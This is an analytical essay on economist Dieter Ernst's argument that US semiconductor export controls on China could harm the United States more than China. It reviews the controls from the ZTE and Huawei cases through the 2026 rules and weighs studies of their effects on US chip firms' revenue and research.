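# Dieter Ernst's critique of US semiconductor export controls

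## Who Dieter Ernst is and which controls he was judging

Dieter Ernst is an economist who studies Asia's electronics industries and the government policies meant to build them up. From 2019 to 2021 he criticised the US export controls on semiconductors, which forbid selling certain chips, chip software and chipmaking equipment abroad without a government licence. He argued that the controls would slow China down but could harm the United States more.

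EE Times' *China vs. US* (2019), a trade press interview published a week after the United States restricted supplies to the Chinese company Huawei, introduces Ernst as a senior fellow at both the Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI), a think tank in Waterloo, Canada, and the East-West Center, a research institution in Honolulu. According to *Dieter Ernst*, a profile on the site of ITIF, a Washington technology think tank, he had earlier advised the OECD in Paris, directed research at the Berkeley Roundtable on the International Economy and taught international business in Copenhagen. He had also testified before the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress. His publications before the controls dealt largely with how research and engineering work moved to Asia and with Chinese innovation policy, which he called a wake-up call for America in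 the title of a 2011 piece.

Ernst's later criticism follows most directly from his 2016 paper for the East-West Center, *China's bold strategy for semiconductors*. In it he considered whether the strategy would prove a zero-sum game, in which one country's gain is another's loss, or a catalyst for cooperation. China's government had published two plans, the National Semiconductor Industry Development Guidelines of June 2014 and Made in China 2025 of May 2015, and had put large sums behind both. It wanted to replace imported chips with Chinese ones and to strengthen both manufacturing and design. Ernst drew on policy documents and interviews with industry experts in China. He thought the strategy had a real chance of success, and he understood why that worried people in the United States and across Asia. But Chinese firms were still far behind the leaders, and he concluded that bringing China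 into the international division of labour in chipmaking made more sense than ever, for the established firms as well as for China. US policy began to move away from such integration in 2018.

### How a chip reaches the market, and why China bought abroad

Making and selling an advanced chip usually involves several companies in several countries. A design company first uses specialised software to lay out the circuits, which in a large processor contain billions of transistors. American firms dominate the market for this software. The design company sends the finished layout to a foundry, a company that manufactures chips for others. The foundry's machines project the pattern onto a silicon wafer, etch it and deposit new material, repeating these steps layer by layer for a couple of months or more. Other firms cut up the wafer, then package and test the chips, which the design company sells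 under its own name. For example, the American company Nvidia designs the best-known AI chips (processors for training and running AI models) and has the Taiwanese foundry TSMC make them.

The industry ranks manufacturing processes by node, a generation name in nanometres, with lower numbers for more advanced processes. TSMC began volume production at 5 nanometres in 2020. SMIC, China's largest foundry, had only reached 14 nanometres at the end of 2019. The most advanced nodes depend on equipment from a handful of suppliers. Only ASML, in the Netherlands, makes the extreme ultraviolet machines that print the finest patterns, and three American companies, Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA, supply much of the equipment for the other steps. According to a 2021 policy brief by the European think tank interface, this cross-border division of labour produced much of the industry's efficiency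 and innovation but also left the regions dependent on one another.

China's demand for chips was unusually large relative to its own production. It produced and exported more electronics than any other country. According to Ernst's paper, it accounted for nearly a third of world demand for chips but produced less than 13 per cent of what it needed. Chips had overtaken crude oil as its biggest import. Chinese companies were better at designing chips than at manufacturing them. HiSilicon, Huawei's chip subsidiary, designed phone processors that competed with American ones, but it used American design software and relied on TSMC to make the chips. The United States could therefore interrupt China's supply by restricting finished chips, design software, foundry services or the equipment inside foundries, and over the following years it restricted all four.

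### ZTE and Huawei, 2018 to 2020

ZTE, a telecommunications equipment maker in Shenzhen, came first. In March 2017 it agreed to penalties of $1.19 billion for illegally shipping equipment to Iran and North Korea and for misleading investigators. The agreement included a seven-year ban on its access to US exports, suspended as long as ZTE kept to the terms. The Commerce Department activated the ban in April 2018 because, according to the department's *Secretary Ross Announces Activation of ZTE Denial Order* (2018), ZTE had lied about disciplining the staff responsible and had paid them full bonuses. The order barred ZTE from every transaction under the Export Administration Regulations, the US rules for exports of commercial technology, and made it unlawful for anyone else to take part in such an export with ZTE.

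ZTE could not make its products without American parts, and the law firm Baker McKenzie notes reports that it had to cease operations. President Trump raised the matter with the Chinese government, and in June the U.S. Department of Commerce agreed to a new settlement. ZTE paid $1 billion and placed another $400 million in escrow. The department called these terms part of the harshest package it had ever imposed in such a case (*Commerce Department Lifts Ban After ZTE Deposits Final Tranche*, 2018). The ban lasted just under three months, ending on 13 July according to the law firm Thompson Hine (2018). The department had said in April that the ban was unrelated to any trade action, but that became harder to believe when it ended after talks between the two governments.

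Huawei, a much larger company in the same city, followed on 16 May 2019, when the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addition of Entities to the Entity List* (2019) added it and 68 affiliates in 26 countries and territories, including HiSilicon. The bureau is the Commerce Department office that runs export controls, and the Entity List names foreign organisations to which nobody may supply controlled US items without a licence. The rule required a licence for every item under the US export regulations, including the most ordinary, with a presumption that the bureau would refuse. As its example of Huawei's conduct, the bureau cited a criminal indictment that concerned breaches of US sanctions on Iran rather than chips.

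Within days, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2019) softened the measure with a second rule. This rule created a temporary general licence for Huawei and the listed affiliates, which let suppliers keep existing networks running and support existing phones. The licence initially lasted 90 days, and the bureau renewed it several times before letting it lapse in August 2020.

The listing cut Huawei off from American chips and software, at least in principle, but Huawei could still have its chips made in Taiwan. Foreign-made goods generally fell under the US rules only if controlled American content exceeded a quarter of their value, and HiSilicon's chips stayed below that. TSMC kept filling Huawei's orders for another year.

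The bureau closed the gap with the foreign direct product rule, which extends US controls to goods that foreign companies make with US technology, software or equipment. On 15 May 2020 it applied a new version of the rule to chips that Huawei designed. Foundries that used American equipment, such as TSMC, now needed a US licence to make these chips for Huawei, although they could deliver those already in production until mid-September. TSMC took no new orders from Huawei after the announcement. Huawei could still buy standard chips designed by other companies, such as MediaTek in Taiwan. On 17 August the bureau extended the rule to any chip that a foreign factory made with the specified US technology or equipment, whoever had designed it, if Huawei was a party to the transaction.

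That left Chinese foundries. In December 2020 the bureau put SMIC on the Entity List, with a presumption of refusal for items needed only to make chips at 10 nanometres and below. Huawei still returned to advanced chips later, with SMIC's help.

### From single companies to whole classes of technology

These are the controls that Ernst judged. His known writings on export controls all date from before October 2022, so they contain no assessment of the system now in force, and anyone who applies his argument to that system is extending it beyond what he wrote.

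On 7 October 2022 the bureau changed its approach by requiring a licence to export whole classes of goods to any buyer in China, whether or not the buyer had done anything to be put on a list. One part of the rules covered AI chips above a set level of performance, including Nvidia's A100 and H100. Another covered equipment and other supplies for Chinese factories that made advanced memory chips or processors at the 16- or 14-nanometre nodes or better. It also barred US citizens and residents from helping such factories without a licence. *China's New Strategy for Waging the Microchip Tech War*, a study by the Washington think tank CSIS that draws on dozens of interviews with executives and officials, describes transformed conditions for a Chinese industry that had until then progressed rapidly, if unevenly.

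The 2022 chip rule set two limits, one on calculating performance and one on how fast a chip exchanges data with other chips. A chip needed a licence only if it reached both. Nvidia lowered the data-exchange speed and sold the modified chips in China as the A800 and H800. On 17 October 2023 the bureau dropped the data-exchange test. The main measure since then has been "total processing performance" (TPP), which multiplies a chip's speed, in trillions of operations a second, by the bit length of the numbers it works on. A chip that carries out 100 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers scores 800. The 2023 rule required a licence for chips scoring 4,800 or more, and added a test of performance per unit of chip area to cover smaller but dense designs. The A800 and H800 needed a licence under the new rule. Nvidia then designed the H20, which scores roughly 2,400, for the Chinese market.

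The H20 stayed legal to export to China for well over a year. On 9 April 2025 the US government told Nvidia that these exports would now need a licence, and Nvidia disclosed this in a securities filing six days later. In mid-July the company announced that the government had promised to grant the licences. The government began issuing them in August, when Trump said that Nvidia would give the government 15 per cent of the revenue.

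Worldwide controls lasted even less time. In January 2025, in its last days, the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a licensing system that sorted all countries into tiers and also covered the trained weights of some AI models. Industry and allied governments protested, and in May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Morrison Foerster.

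### The relaxation of December 2025 and the position in late 2026

On 8 December 2025 Trump announced that he would allow sales to China of Nvidia's H200 and a comparable AMD chip in return for a 25 per cent fee to the US government, according to a legal analysis on JD Supra. This was a much larger concession than allowing sales of the H20, because the H200 has a TPP of about 15,800 by Nvidia's published specifications, more than six times the H20's.

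The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put the policy into effect on 15 January. Exporters still need a licence, but for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second, the bureau now decides applications case by case instead of presuming refusal. The applicant has to meet a long list of conditions. Sales to China must not delay any order from a US customer or divert foundry capacity from chips for US users, and total shipments to China and Macau may not exceed half of what the seller has shipped for use in the United States. An independent American laboratory must test the chips before they leave. The buyer must screen its own customers so that nobody on a US blacklist can use the chips remotely. The relaxed policy applies only to exports from the United States, so chips from TSMC's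 factories in Taiwan have to enter the country, where the 25 per cent is collected as a tariff, before going on to China.

In November 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security tightened the controls to stop Chinese companies getting around import restrictions by renting time on advanced chips in other countries. *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), in force since 19 November, requires a licence to supply advanced chips to any data centre in the world that the supplier knows will provide large amounts of computing power to companies headquartered in China or other countries under a US arms embargo. Morrison Foerster give the threshold as a combined TPP of 12 million, which is about 760 H200s. Data centres that already provide such services have 90 days to get a licence. Recommendation systems for shops and social media are exempt. The rule also requires licences for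 advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, because buyers there might pass them on, with an exception for US-owned companies. It makes it harder for some chip designers to persuade a foundry that their product is not a restricted AI chip, and it formally repeals the AI Diffusion Rule. Morrison Foerster see a long but uneven expansion of the controls since October 2022, and the H200 policy looks like one of the interruptions.

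The bureau says in the January rule that it aims to preserve US technological superiority and ensure that China's advanced computing capabilities do not exceed those of the United States. The November rule adds the aim of denying China the computing power for models that could support military and intelligence work, including weapons of mass destruction and cyberattacks.

Sales under the January policy started slowly and then stopped. In July Jeffrey Kessler, a senior Commerce Department official, told Congress that only a very small quantity of H200s had reached mainland China and Hong Kong, as Quaggin (2026) reported in *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals*. By then the Chinese government was running its own licensing system. In August it let in the first deliveries, to the internet companies ByteDance and Tencent. James (2026) reported in *H200 AI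 GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* that each company had to keep most of its US-approved allowance outside the mainland.

Nvidia sold $2.4 billion worth of H200-generation products to China in the quarter to 25 October. On 17 November its interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said it was no longer shipping them and had no current plans to resume, but she gave no reason. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) cites Reuters reports that about 600,000 H200s were stuck in Hong Kong because Beijing had withheld approval for large-scale imports. Washington had cleared ten Chinese companies to buy the chip, but China was now limiting sales more tightly than the US. The Chinese government wanted to reduce the country's dependence on US technology, even as its companies ran short of computing power.

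## Ernst's argument that the controls can backfire

Ernst opposed restricting technology ties with China a year before the United States put Huawei on the Entity List. Ernst (2018) wrote on 1 May in the East-West Wire, the East-West Center's commentary service, that Americans exaggerated the Chinese threat in AI. China had huge data sets, but it was weak in advanced algorithms and in designing and making chips. Fewer than a dozen of its universities had advanced AI programmes, compared with many dozens in the United States. The Trump administration was considering restrictions on Chinese students and researchers, and many Americans also wanted limits on trade and investment. Ernst called this response "myopic and self-destructive". He thought that it was too late to block China's rise in advanced technology, that American chip makers could not do without the Chinese market, and that American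 AI researchers needed Chinese colleagues. At the 2017 meeting of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, researchers based in China had nearly as many papers as those based in the United States.

He did not mention ZTE in that article, although the Commerce Department had activated its ban on the company two weeks earlier, and he has no known commentary on the case. Others made a similar argument about it. In *ZTE and Building America's Competitors*, a CSIS commentary, Lewis accepted that ZTE deserved punishment but preferred large additional fines to cutting the company off from its American suppliers, which might speed up foreign competition.

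In the EE Times interview of May 2019, Ernst said he expected the damage from the Huawei restrictions to be "much more serious and long-lasting than normally assumed in the media". He had just returned from field research in China's AI industry, which he used in a report for CIGI the following spring, *Competing in Artificial Intelligence Chips* (Ernst, 2020). In it, he asked whether the export restrictions would cripple China's AI ambitions or force it to race ahead on its own. Ernst, who had worked with Tsinghua University in Beijing, called the conflict a "technology war", meaning that the two countries were using technology restrictions as weapons. EE Times' *Debunking the Myth of China's AI Superiority* (2020) presented the 70-page, peer-reviewed study as a challenge to the common American belief that China was building a lead in AI.

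Ernst followed the report with two short articles: *China may forge ahead of the US in AI chip race*, in the South China Morning Post in April 2020, and a condensed version of the report for the East-West Wire in June (Ernst, 2020). He argued that Chinese AI companies had grown by buying foreign chips and so had little reason to invest in research, which left them exposed when the United States cut off supplies. The controls would therefore slow these companies down, but would also push China to make its own chips or buy them elsewhere, make American suppliers lose their customers' trust, and interrupt an exchange of knowledge that both countries' AI industries relied on.

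### Why Chinese companies relied on foreign chips

An AI developer needs data, algorithms and computing power. Ernst thought most research on China's strategy had focused too much on data. The central claim of *Competing in artificial intelligence chips* is that China's achievements in AI lacked a solid foundation in advanced chips, which left the country vulnerable if somebody interrupted the supply. Better chips give a company more computing power for less energy. Ernst described companies with access to the best chips as "in the fast lane", where one improvement helps bring about the next.

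China's planners had largely neglected computing power because they assumed that the country could always buy chips. For years that was true. A small group of American firms designed most of the chips behind Chinese AI applications, and factories in Taiwan made them. As Ernst explained in June 2020, buying chips let Chinese companies prosper without doing advanced research. They used their large databases and a big supply of low-paid graduates to build applications for a huge domestic market.

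Chinese universities and public institutes did some research at the frontier, but little of their work reached industry. Ernst traced this separation partly to the Soviet planning system, under which enterprises met production targets while national academies did the research. Schneider (2020), writing about the report for the news site TechNode, adds that two of Ernst's interview contacts at consumer AI companies had researchers from public organisations consulting for them on the side. In the United States, by contrast, Ernst saw ideas moving constantly between universities, start-ups and projects funded by the Defense Department. American companies also recruited the best graduates of the leading universities, many of them Chinese.

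His fieldwork supports this part of the argument best, since people inside Chinese companies could tell him how much research they did and whom they worked with. It is harder to show that imported chips caused the lack of research. The legacy of Soviet planning would have kept companies and institutes apart even if China had imported no chips. If this separation was the main cause, an embargo would give Chinese companies a motive to do research without giving them the means. Ernst seems to have believed something like this, since he expected "islands of technological excellence" to persist alongside deep structural weaknesses in the Chinese AI chip industry.

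### How far behind China was in 2020

Ernst found the most capability in three large companies. Huawei, Alibaba and the search company Baidu had all shown that they could design sophisticated AI chips, and had built up new technical and managerial skills. Similar skills were appearing in a few AI chip "unicorns", start-ups valued at more than $1 billion. But he described all this as work in progress and expected full independence in designing and making leading-edge AI chips to take years.

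According to Schneider, the start-ups mostly designed chips for inference (running a finished AI model), which is technically less demanding than training one. Only Huawei's HiSilicon could compete with the American giants as an equal in any part of the market. But HiSilicon, the strongest Chinese designer, depended on TSMC for 7-nanometre chips, which left it badly exposed to American pressure. Schneider noted that Huawei's best phones still contained foreign parts, although the company had prepared for US action for years.

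Schneider quotes a passage on how innovation in semiconductors was moving away from manufacturing and towards chip design and packaging. He thought this left an opening for a Chinese newcomer, since Chinese companies were stronger in design than in manufacturing.

Ernst wrote in the South China Morning Post that American companies had consistently held nearly half of the world semiconductor market, while production in China came to about 5 per cent. The comparison is a little uneven because it sets the sales of American companies, which have many of their chips made in Taiwan, against output inside China. The Chinese figure is close to the share calculated from the demand and production numbers in his 2016 paper, about 4 per cent of the world total.

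Ernst's two figures for SMIC are compatible. In April he put the foundry more than three years behind in leading-edge process technology, and in June he reported that industry experts expected it to need a decade to close the gap with TSMC. A three-year lag means that SMIC can do today what TSMC could do three years ago. Because TSMC is also advancing, SMIC would stay three years behind if it only matched TSMC's pace. To catch up in ten years, it would have to make thirteen years' worth of TSMC's progress, which means advancing about 30 per cent faster than the world leader for a whole decade. The experts' estimate was therefore, if anything, fairly generous to SMIC. It also predates the December 2020 restrictions on SMIC's own supplies, which made such a pace harder to reach.

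### How the harm reaches the United States

Ernst expected Huawei to respond to the ban by working harder at self-reliance and by buying components from Europe and other parts of Asia. American suppliers would lose those sales, and they were also losing what he called their "privileged status as trustworthy suppliers". A company that designs a product around a particular chip depends on the supplier for years. If Washington can stop deliveries at any time, a slightly worse chip from another country may be the safer choice, even for a buyer not on any American list.

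Ernst could doubt China's ability to catch up and still expect the controls to backfire, because an American company loses a sale whether the order goes to a Chinese competitor or a Korean one. Much of the damage he described would therefore come long before China could make its own advanced chips.

The route through other countries soon narrowed, however. Ernst wrote his newspaper article a month before the United States applied the foreign direct product rule to Huawei in May 2020. By August the rule covered nearly any advanced chip that a European or Asian supplier could have offered Huawei in place of an American one. In June Ernst called the May version a significant extension of US trade law beyond American borders, but he did not return to the question of where Huawei would now buy its chips. The rule protected American chip companies from some of the competition he had in mind, but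 it also gave foreign factories a reason to avoid American machines, which could spread the loss of trust from chip suppliers to equipment makers.

The figures in circulation at the time make it hard to tell how much American companies had at stake. Schneider says, without naming a source, that Qualcomm got 67 per cent of its revenue from China, the memory maker Micron 57 per cent and Broadcom 49 per cent. But companies often report revenue by where they deliver the chips, so much of this revenue comes from parts for phones and computers that foreign brands assemble in China, and a ban on selling to Huawei would not affect it. Schneider also points out that American semiconductor firms spend nearly a fifth of their revenue on research and development, so a large fall in sales would hurt their competitiveness later unless the government made up the difference.

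Ernst also worried that the controls would harm research. Under the US rules, telling a foreign national about a technology can count as exporting it and require a licence. He thought that blocking the exchange of knowledge would cut off the "lifeblood" of the global AI industry. This overstates the law's reach. The US had applied the principle to controlled technology since the 1990s, and published research is exempt, so scientists could go on reading and citing each other's papers. The damage would have to come through visas, joint projects and universities' caution. Schneider saw signs of it, such as a Huawei researcher who had to give a conference talk remotely because of a travel ban. But he expected a split in the research community to harm rising Chinese researchers more than established Western ones, which counts against the idea that the United States would lose more. He suggested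 counting how often researchers on the two sides wrote papers together, which could have quantified Ernst's claim.

The controls also changed incentives inside China. Ernst acknowledged that Beijing had been pushing for self-reliance well before the Trump administration acted. But Youshu, an anonymous blogger whom Schneider quotes, argued that the controls gave Chinese companies a reason to switch to domestic suppliers. In Youshu's account, private companies had been happy with their American suppliers, and state-owned ones had told their superiors that no good alternatives existed. After the restrictions, orders went to Chinese suppliers even where their products were not very good, and the suppliers could spend the revenue on research. Schneider considered Ernst more pessimistic than Youshu about the likely results.

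### Slowing China and the value of delay

Ernst was more certain about some of these effects than others. In the South China Morning Post, he wrote that the restrictions would "no doubt" slow China's push into AI and semiconductors, and he was equally definite that US suppliers would suffer. He was less certain that the United States would be hurt more than China, writing only that technology warfare "may end up hurting the US even more", in particular its semiconductor and AI industries. In June he mentioned negative effects on countries around the world, including the United States, without ranking them. The newspaper's headline about China forging ahead goes well beyond his text, most of which is about how far China had to go.

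To show that the United States would lose more, Ernst would have had to compare the two countries' losses, but he did not estimate the size of either in the two articles. China stood to lose years of progress in AI, while the United States stood to lose sales, trust and contact with foreign researchers. Ernst did his field research in China, so it could not supply evidence of the American losses. At least part of it also took place before or just around the Huawei listing in May 2019, too early for his contacts to know how they would cope with the tighter rules of 2020. He therefore inferred the greater American harm from how customers and suppliers usually behave. The inference is reasonable, but the evidence for it is much thinner than the evidence for China's weakness.

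He also left out what a delay might be worth to American security. Defenders of the controls regard the delay as the main benefit, and Ernst's own description of the AI industry partly supports them. If, as he describes, improvements reinforce one another at companies with the best chips, companies without those chips fall further behind each year. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* puts the growth in computing power for the most advanced training runs at 4.2 times a year on average since 2018. At that rate, a developer with last year's computing power has less than a quarter of what it needs for this year's leading model. A government that fears Chinese military uses of AI might accept large commercial losses for such a lead, even if American industry lost more money than Chinese industry.

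One reply on Ernst's side is that the United States has this power over China only because China depends on American technology. Each time Washington uses the power, it gives Chinese companies another reason to end that dependence. The United States could therefore delay China by a few years now but lose its influence over Chinese computing later. That trade-off depends on how quickly China can replace the technology it has lost. Progress has so far been slow in AI chips, and the research group Epoch AI expects Huawei's to trail Nvidia's by three to four years until at least 2030.

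### "Porous and meandering" decoupling, and Ernst's advice

Ernst believed that decoupling, the unwinding of trade, investment and knowledge ties between the United States and China, was real, and that the Covid-19 pandemic had added to it. But he called it "porous and meandering". Few American semiconductor firms had moved their affiliates out of China by June 2020, because they depended too heavily on the Chinese market. Industry and research universities were lobbying against a break. He therefore thought Washington might tighten its restrictions gradually instead of in one destructive push, which would leave room for pragmatic responses.

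Gaps in the controls reduce the harm to both countries at first, as when TSMC kept filling Huawei's orders for a year after the listing. But they do less to reassure Chinese buyers. A company that can get American chips this year but doesn't know whether it can next year still has good reason to look for another supplier, and gradual tightening gives it time to do so. Controls with gaps could therefore lose much of their power to delay China's progress while keeping most of the pressure on Chinese companies to replace American suppliers. Ernst did not draw this conclusion in either article, though it fits his premises and would have strengthened his case.

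Ernst wanted the United States to support the rule of law in international trade again, so that companies could rely on stable and predictable rules. He thought repairing the damage would take quite some time. The proposal is the vaguest part of his argument. One of the measures he criticised, from April 2020, restricted sales to Chinese companies with known links to the military. He offered no test for when such a restriction is justified, so a reader who agreed with him about Huawei would still not know which controls to keep.

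Ernst gave more specific advice to China, where rivalry between government agencies had fragmented policy. He recommended a single strategy for innovation, industry and trade, with much closer links between universities and companies. He also wanted Beijing to stop treating progress in AI as a zero-sum contest and to protect foreign companies from forced technology transfer, where they must hand over know-how as a condition of doing business. He said several policies could force such transfers, including cybersecurity certification, government purchasing rules that exclude foreign suppliers, and compulsory licensing, where a government makes a patent owner let others use an invention. He therefore held both governments responsible for the conflict. There is some tension in his advice, because a better-coordinated Chinese industrial policy was exactly what many supporters of the controls feared.

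Neither government moved in the direction Ernst recommended. *Supply Chain Regulation in the Service of Geopolitics* (Ernst, 2021), a CIGI paper from August of that year and his latest known text on the subject, discusses President Biden's review of American supply chains and a large China-focused bill in the Senate. He saw a return to economic nationalism, with support from across the political spectrum. In China, Jiang Jinquan, director of the Communist Party's Central Policy Research Office, was arguing that the technology sector was too vulnerable to disruption by policy decisions. The paper also draws on April 2021 interviews with industry experts, who described the priorities of a Chinese committee drafting China's own standards for integrated circuits.

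## Whether the controls cost US firms revenue and research

Ernst expected American chip companies to lose sales but did not estimate how much. When he wrote his newspaper article, Varas and Varadarajan had already published projections for Boston Consulting Group (BCG) in *How Trade Restrictions with China Could End US Leadership in Semiconductors* (March 2020). The Semiconductor Industry Association commissioned the work. It represents American chip companies, which wanted to keep selling to China, though BCG took sole responsibility for the analysis.

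### How lost sales could reduce research

A chip company spends much of its money before it sells anything. It pays engineers for years to design a new processor, and if it makes its own chips, it also needs factories, which cost about $15 billion each at the leading edge. Each extra chip then costs little to make compared with its price. In 2018, American chip companies kept 62 cents of every dollar of sales after paying for production. At that margin, a company that loses $10 of its $100 in sales saves only $3.80 in production costs. It loses the other $6.20 in gross profit, which is about a third of what a typical American chip company of that size spends on research.

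Varas and Varadarajan describe American leadership as a cycle in which high spending on research leads to better chips, which bring in the sales and margins that pay for more research. If sales fall far enough, the cycle reverses, and lower research spending leads to weaker chips and a further loss of sales. CSIS's *Collateral Damage*, a commentary on the controls of 2022 and 2023, calls the worst case a "death spiral".

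In 2018 American semiconductor companies had $226 billion in revenue and spent about $40 billion of it, roughly 18 per cent, on research and development. BCG estimated that a ban on all sales to Chinese customers would eventually reduce their revenue to $143 billion. If they kept spending the same share on research and development, that spending would fall to about $25 billion, which is within BCG's own range of $16 billion to $28 billion. The low end assumes that companies cut research proportionally more than their revenue falls, to protect their shareholders' returns.

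The example assumes that research spending stays proportional to revenue, that no other customers buy the chips China would have bought, and that the government pays for none of the missing research. The $143 billion also already includes part of the spiral. Of the $83 billion drop in revenue, $62 billion comes from Chinese customers replacing American chips. BCG expected $4 billion to come back as Chinese device makers lost sales abroad. The remaining $25 billion is lost because American products would fall behind once research shrank. Without that $25 billion loss, revenue would be $168 billion and research, at the same ratio, about $30 billion.

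BCG also modelled a milder case in which the Entity List stayed as it was. American companies would lose 16 per cent of their revenue, or $36 billion, and their share of the world market would fall from 48 to 40 per cent within three to five years. Only about $8 billion of the lost revenue would come from cutting off the listed companies, while about $19 billion would come from other Chinese companies switching suppliers in case they were listed next. This is close to Ernst's claim about lost trust, but BCG assumed the switching and did not observe it. Its model assumed that Chinese buyers would replace at least half of their American supplies of any product for which a foreign rival had at least a tenth of the world market.

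BCG's milder projection did not come true. The US share of the world market was 50.4 per cent in 2024, even though Washington had by then extended its controls well beyond the 2019 listings. BCG had not foreseen the demand for AI chips. It had also assumed that Asian and European suppliers could use American software and equipment and still sell freely to China, but the foreign direct product rule ended that freedom for Huawei's suppliers within months.

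### ITIF's two estimates

ITIF, which receives part of its funding from technology companies and wants few controls, published two estimates in late 2025. *Decoupling Risks* (Long 2025) repeated BCG's exercise with newer figures. American chip companies sold about $77 billion of chips to China in 2024, out of $318 billion worldwide. It estimates that a full break with China would cost them the full $77 billion in the first year and reduce their research spending by 24 per cent, or about $14 billion.

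The 24 per cent is China's share of American chip sales, because Long held the ratio of research to revenue constant. BCG's figure is almost the same, about 26 per cent, excluding the knock-on loss. The agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because both models take the link between sales and research as given. Long also assumed that the United States would not use the foreign direct product rule, so in the model foreign rivals gain all the sales that American companies lose. South Korean firms gain the most, about $21 billion, and Chinese firms only $9 billion.

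Full decoupling is hypothetical, and Long describes the actual controls as limited. The scenario closest to the early controls is a ban on selling to listed companies. In that scenario, US firms lose $7.7 billion a year, and their research spending falls by a little over $1 billion.

The other estimate concerns Huawei alone. Balbontin (2025), in *Backfire*, calculated that the restrictions cost American companies at least $33 billion in sales to Huawei from 2021 to 2024. This too is a modelled figure, because the licences are not public and nobody outside the companies and the Commerce Department knows what Huawei bought. Before the restrictions, about a third of Huawei's operating costs went to American suppliers. Balbontin assumed that this share then fell to 15 per cent, although anecdotal reports put it at 5 to 10 per cent. He compared the result with four scenarios without the controls.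 Two used Huawei's actual sales, and the other two assumed that its sales followed the average of Western competitors such as Ericsson and Apple. In each pair, one scenario had Huawei keeping its American suppliers and the other had it already planning to drop them all by 2027. The estimated losses ranged from $33.9 billion to $46.9 billion, and Balbontin used the lowest.

That works out at more than $8 billion a year, including software and other components as well as chips. This is plausible, given that American exports to Huawei were about $11 billion a year when the listing took effect. It is under 3 per cent of the $318 billion in chip sales in 2024, but a few suppliers depended on Huawei far more than the average. In 2019 Huawei accounted for 13 per cent of revenue at Qorvo, which makes radio chips for phones, and bought a similar share of Micron's output. It accounted for around 4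 per cent of revenue at Texas Instruments and Broadcom.

### Measured losses

Revenue at the leading American chip companies fell after the Huawei listing. Varas and Varadarajan report that the median company sold 4 to 9 per cent less than a year earlier in each of the next three quarters. But world chip sales fell by about 12 per cent in 2019, mostly because memory prices collapsed, so many of these companies would have had a bad year anyway. Isolating the effect of the controls requires comparing companies that lost a customer because of them with similar companies that did not.

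*Securing Technological Leadership?* (Crosignani, Han and colleagues, 2024), a study for the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, examined American suppliers to Chinese organisations on the Entity List and two related US lists. The researchers work at the Federal Reserve and the University of Massachusetts Amherst and have no obvious commercial interest in the result. They identified the suppliers using a commercial database of business relationships, then compared each one with other American companies of similar size in the same industry that exported to China but had no listed customers. The comparison ran from three years before a customer's listing to three years after it.

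The suppliers' revenue fell by 8.6 per cent relative to the comparison group, and their workforce by 6.6 per cent. Operating profit fell by a quarter of its usual level. Banks lent them less and charged them more. Their shares lost 2.5 per cent in the weeks around the announcement, after adjusting for wider market movements. The loss averaged $857 million per company and totalled about $130 billion for all 156 suppliers in the share-price sample.

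The $130 billion is a fall in market value, and people often misread it. CSIS's commentary attributes it to the rules of October 2022, but Crosignani and colleagues calculated it by adding up the stock market's reactions to 250 listings across all industries between 2010 and 2022. Their company accounts also end in 2022, so the study has almost no evidence on the effects of controls on whole classes of chips. The revenue estimate leaves out 17 cases in which a customer's first listing did not bring the supplier's largest fall in share price, which biases the sample towards companies that investors expected to suffer. Including those cases gives similar but less precise results.

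The suppliers also lost Chinese customers who were not on any list. They lost 50 to 75 per cent more of these customers than the comparison group did, gained far fewer new ones, and found no replacements in the United States or allied countries within three years. Crosignani and colleagues think the suppliers were avoiding buyers who might resell to a listed company or end up on a list themselves. Ernst's explanation, that the buyers stopped trusting American suppliers, fits the data just as well, because the database records when a relationship ended but not who ended it.

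A Census Bureau working paper, *CTRL+EXP+DEL* (2026), found a similar spillover from the restrictions the United States placed on exports to Russia in 2014. The affected companies also exported less of their other products and sold less to other countries, and their average payroll fell. So the wider damage does not seem to be limited to controls on China.

The New York Fed study is less helpful to Ernst on research. Crosignani and colleagues did not measure research spending, but they found no significant drop in capital spending, which includes buildings and equipment. The suppliers cut jobs but kept investing, which suggests that they absorbed the loss without changing their long-term plans.

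One company, Teradyne, does fit the full sequence from lost sales to reduced research. It makes machines that test finished chips, and its main competitor is Advantest in Japan. The Huawei restrictions applied to Teradyne but not Advantest, so Huawei bought from Advantest. Balbontin reports that Advantest's share of the market rose from 43 per cent in 2020 to 58 per cent in 2024, while Teradyne's shrank by about as much. Advantest raised its research spending by roughly half, while Teradyne's fell after adjusting for inflation. But losing Huawei's business was only one reason for these changes. Demand for phone chips, an important market for Teradyne, slumped in 2022 and 2023, and Advantest had more business testing AI chips.

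China's retaliation also cost American companies some sales. In 2023 Beijing barred Micron's memory chips from critical infrastructure, and according to Long the company now intends to stop supplying server chips to China. CSIS's commentary links the ban to a 49 per cent drop in Micron's revenue that year. Most of that drop must have had another cause, because the ban came only about three months before Micron's financial year ended and memory prices had already crashed.

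### A study that found no harm to innovation

In *Did U.S. Semiconductor Export Controls Harm Innovation?*, CSIS visiting fellow Andreas Schumacher looked at research directly and found no sign of damage. CSIS takes donations from companies and governments. Schumacher studied the 30 companies that made up the Philadelphia Semiconductor Index, a stock index of leading chip firms, in September 2024. He used what their managers had told investors on earnings calls to sort the companies by whether the Huawei listing of 2019 or the controls of October 2022 had affected them. Two companies were affected by both. For each set of controls, he compared research spending in the two years before with the two years after, giving every company equal weight so the largest would not dominate.

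After the Huawei listing, research spending grew by about 30 per cent at both affected and unaffected companies. Patent filings grew by 21 per cent at the affected companies and 12 per cent at the others. After the 2022 controls, the affected companies raised research spending by 68 per cent and the others by 27 per cent. It was too early to count patents for that period because offices publish applications 18 months after filing. Schumacher found no case of managers telling investors that the controls had reduced innovation.

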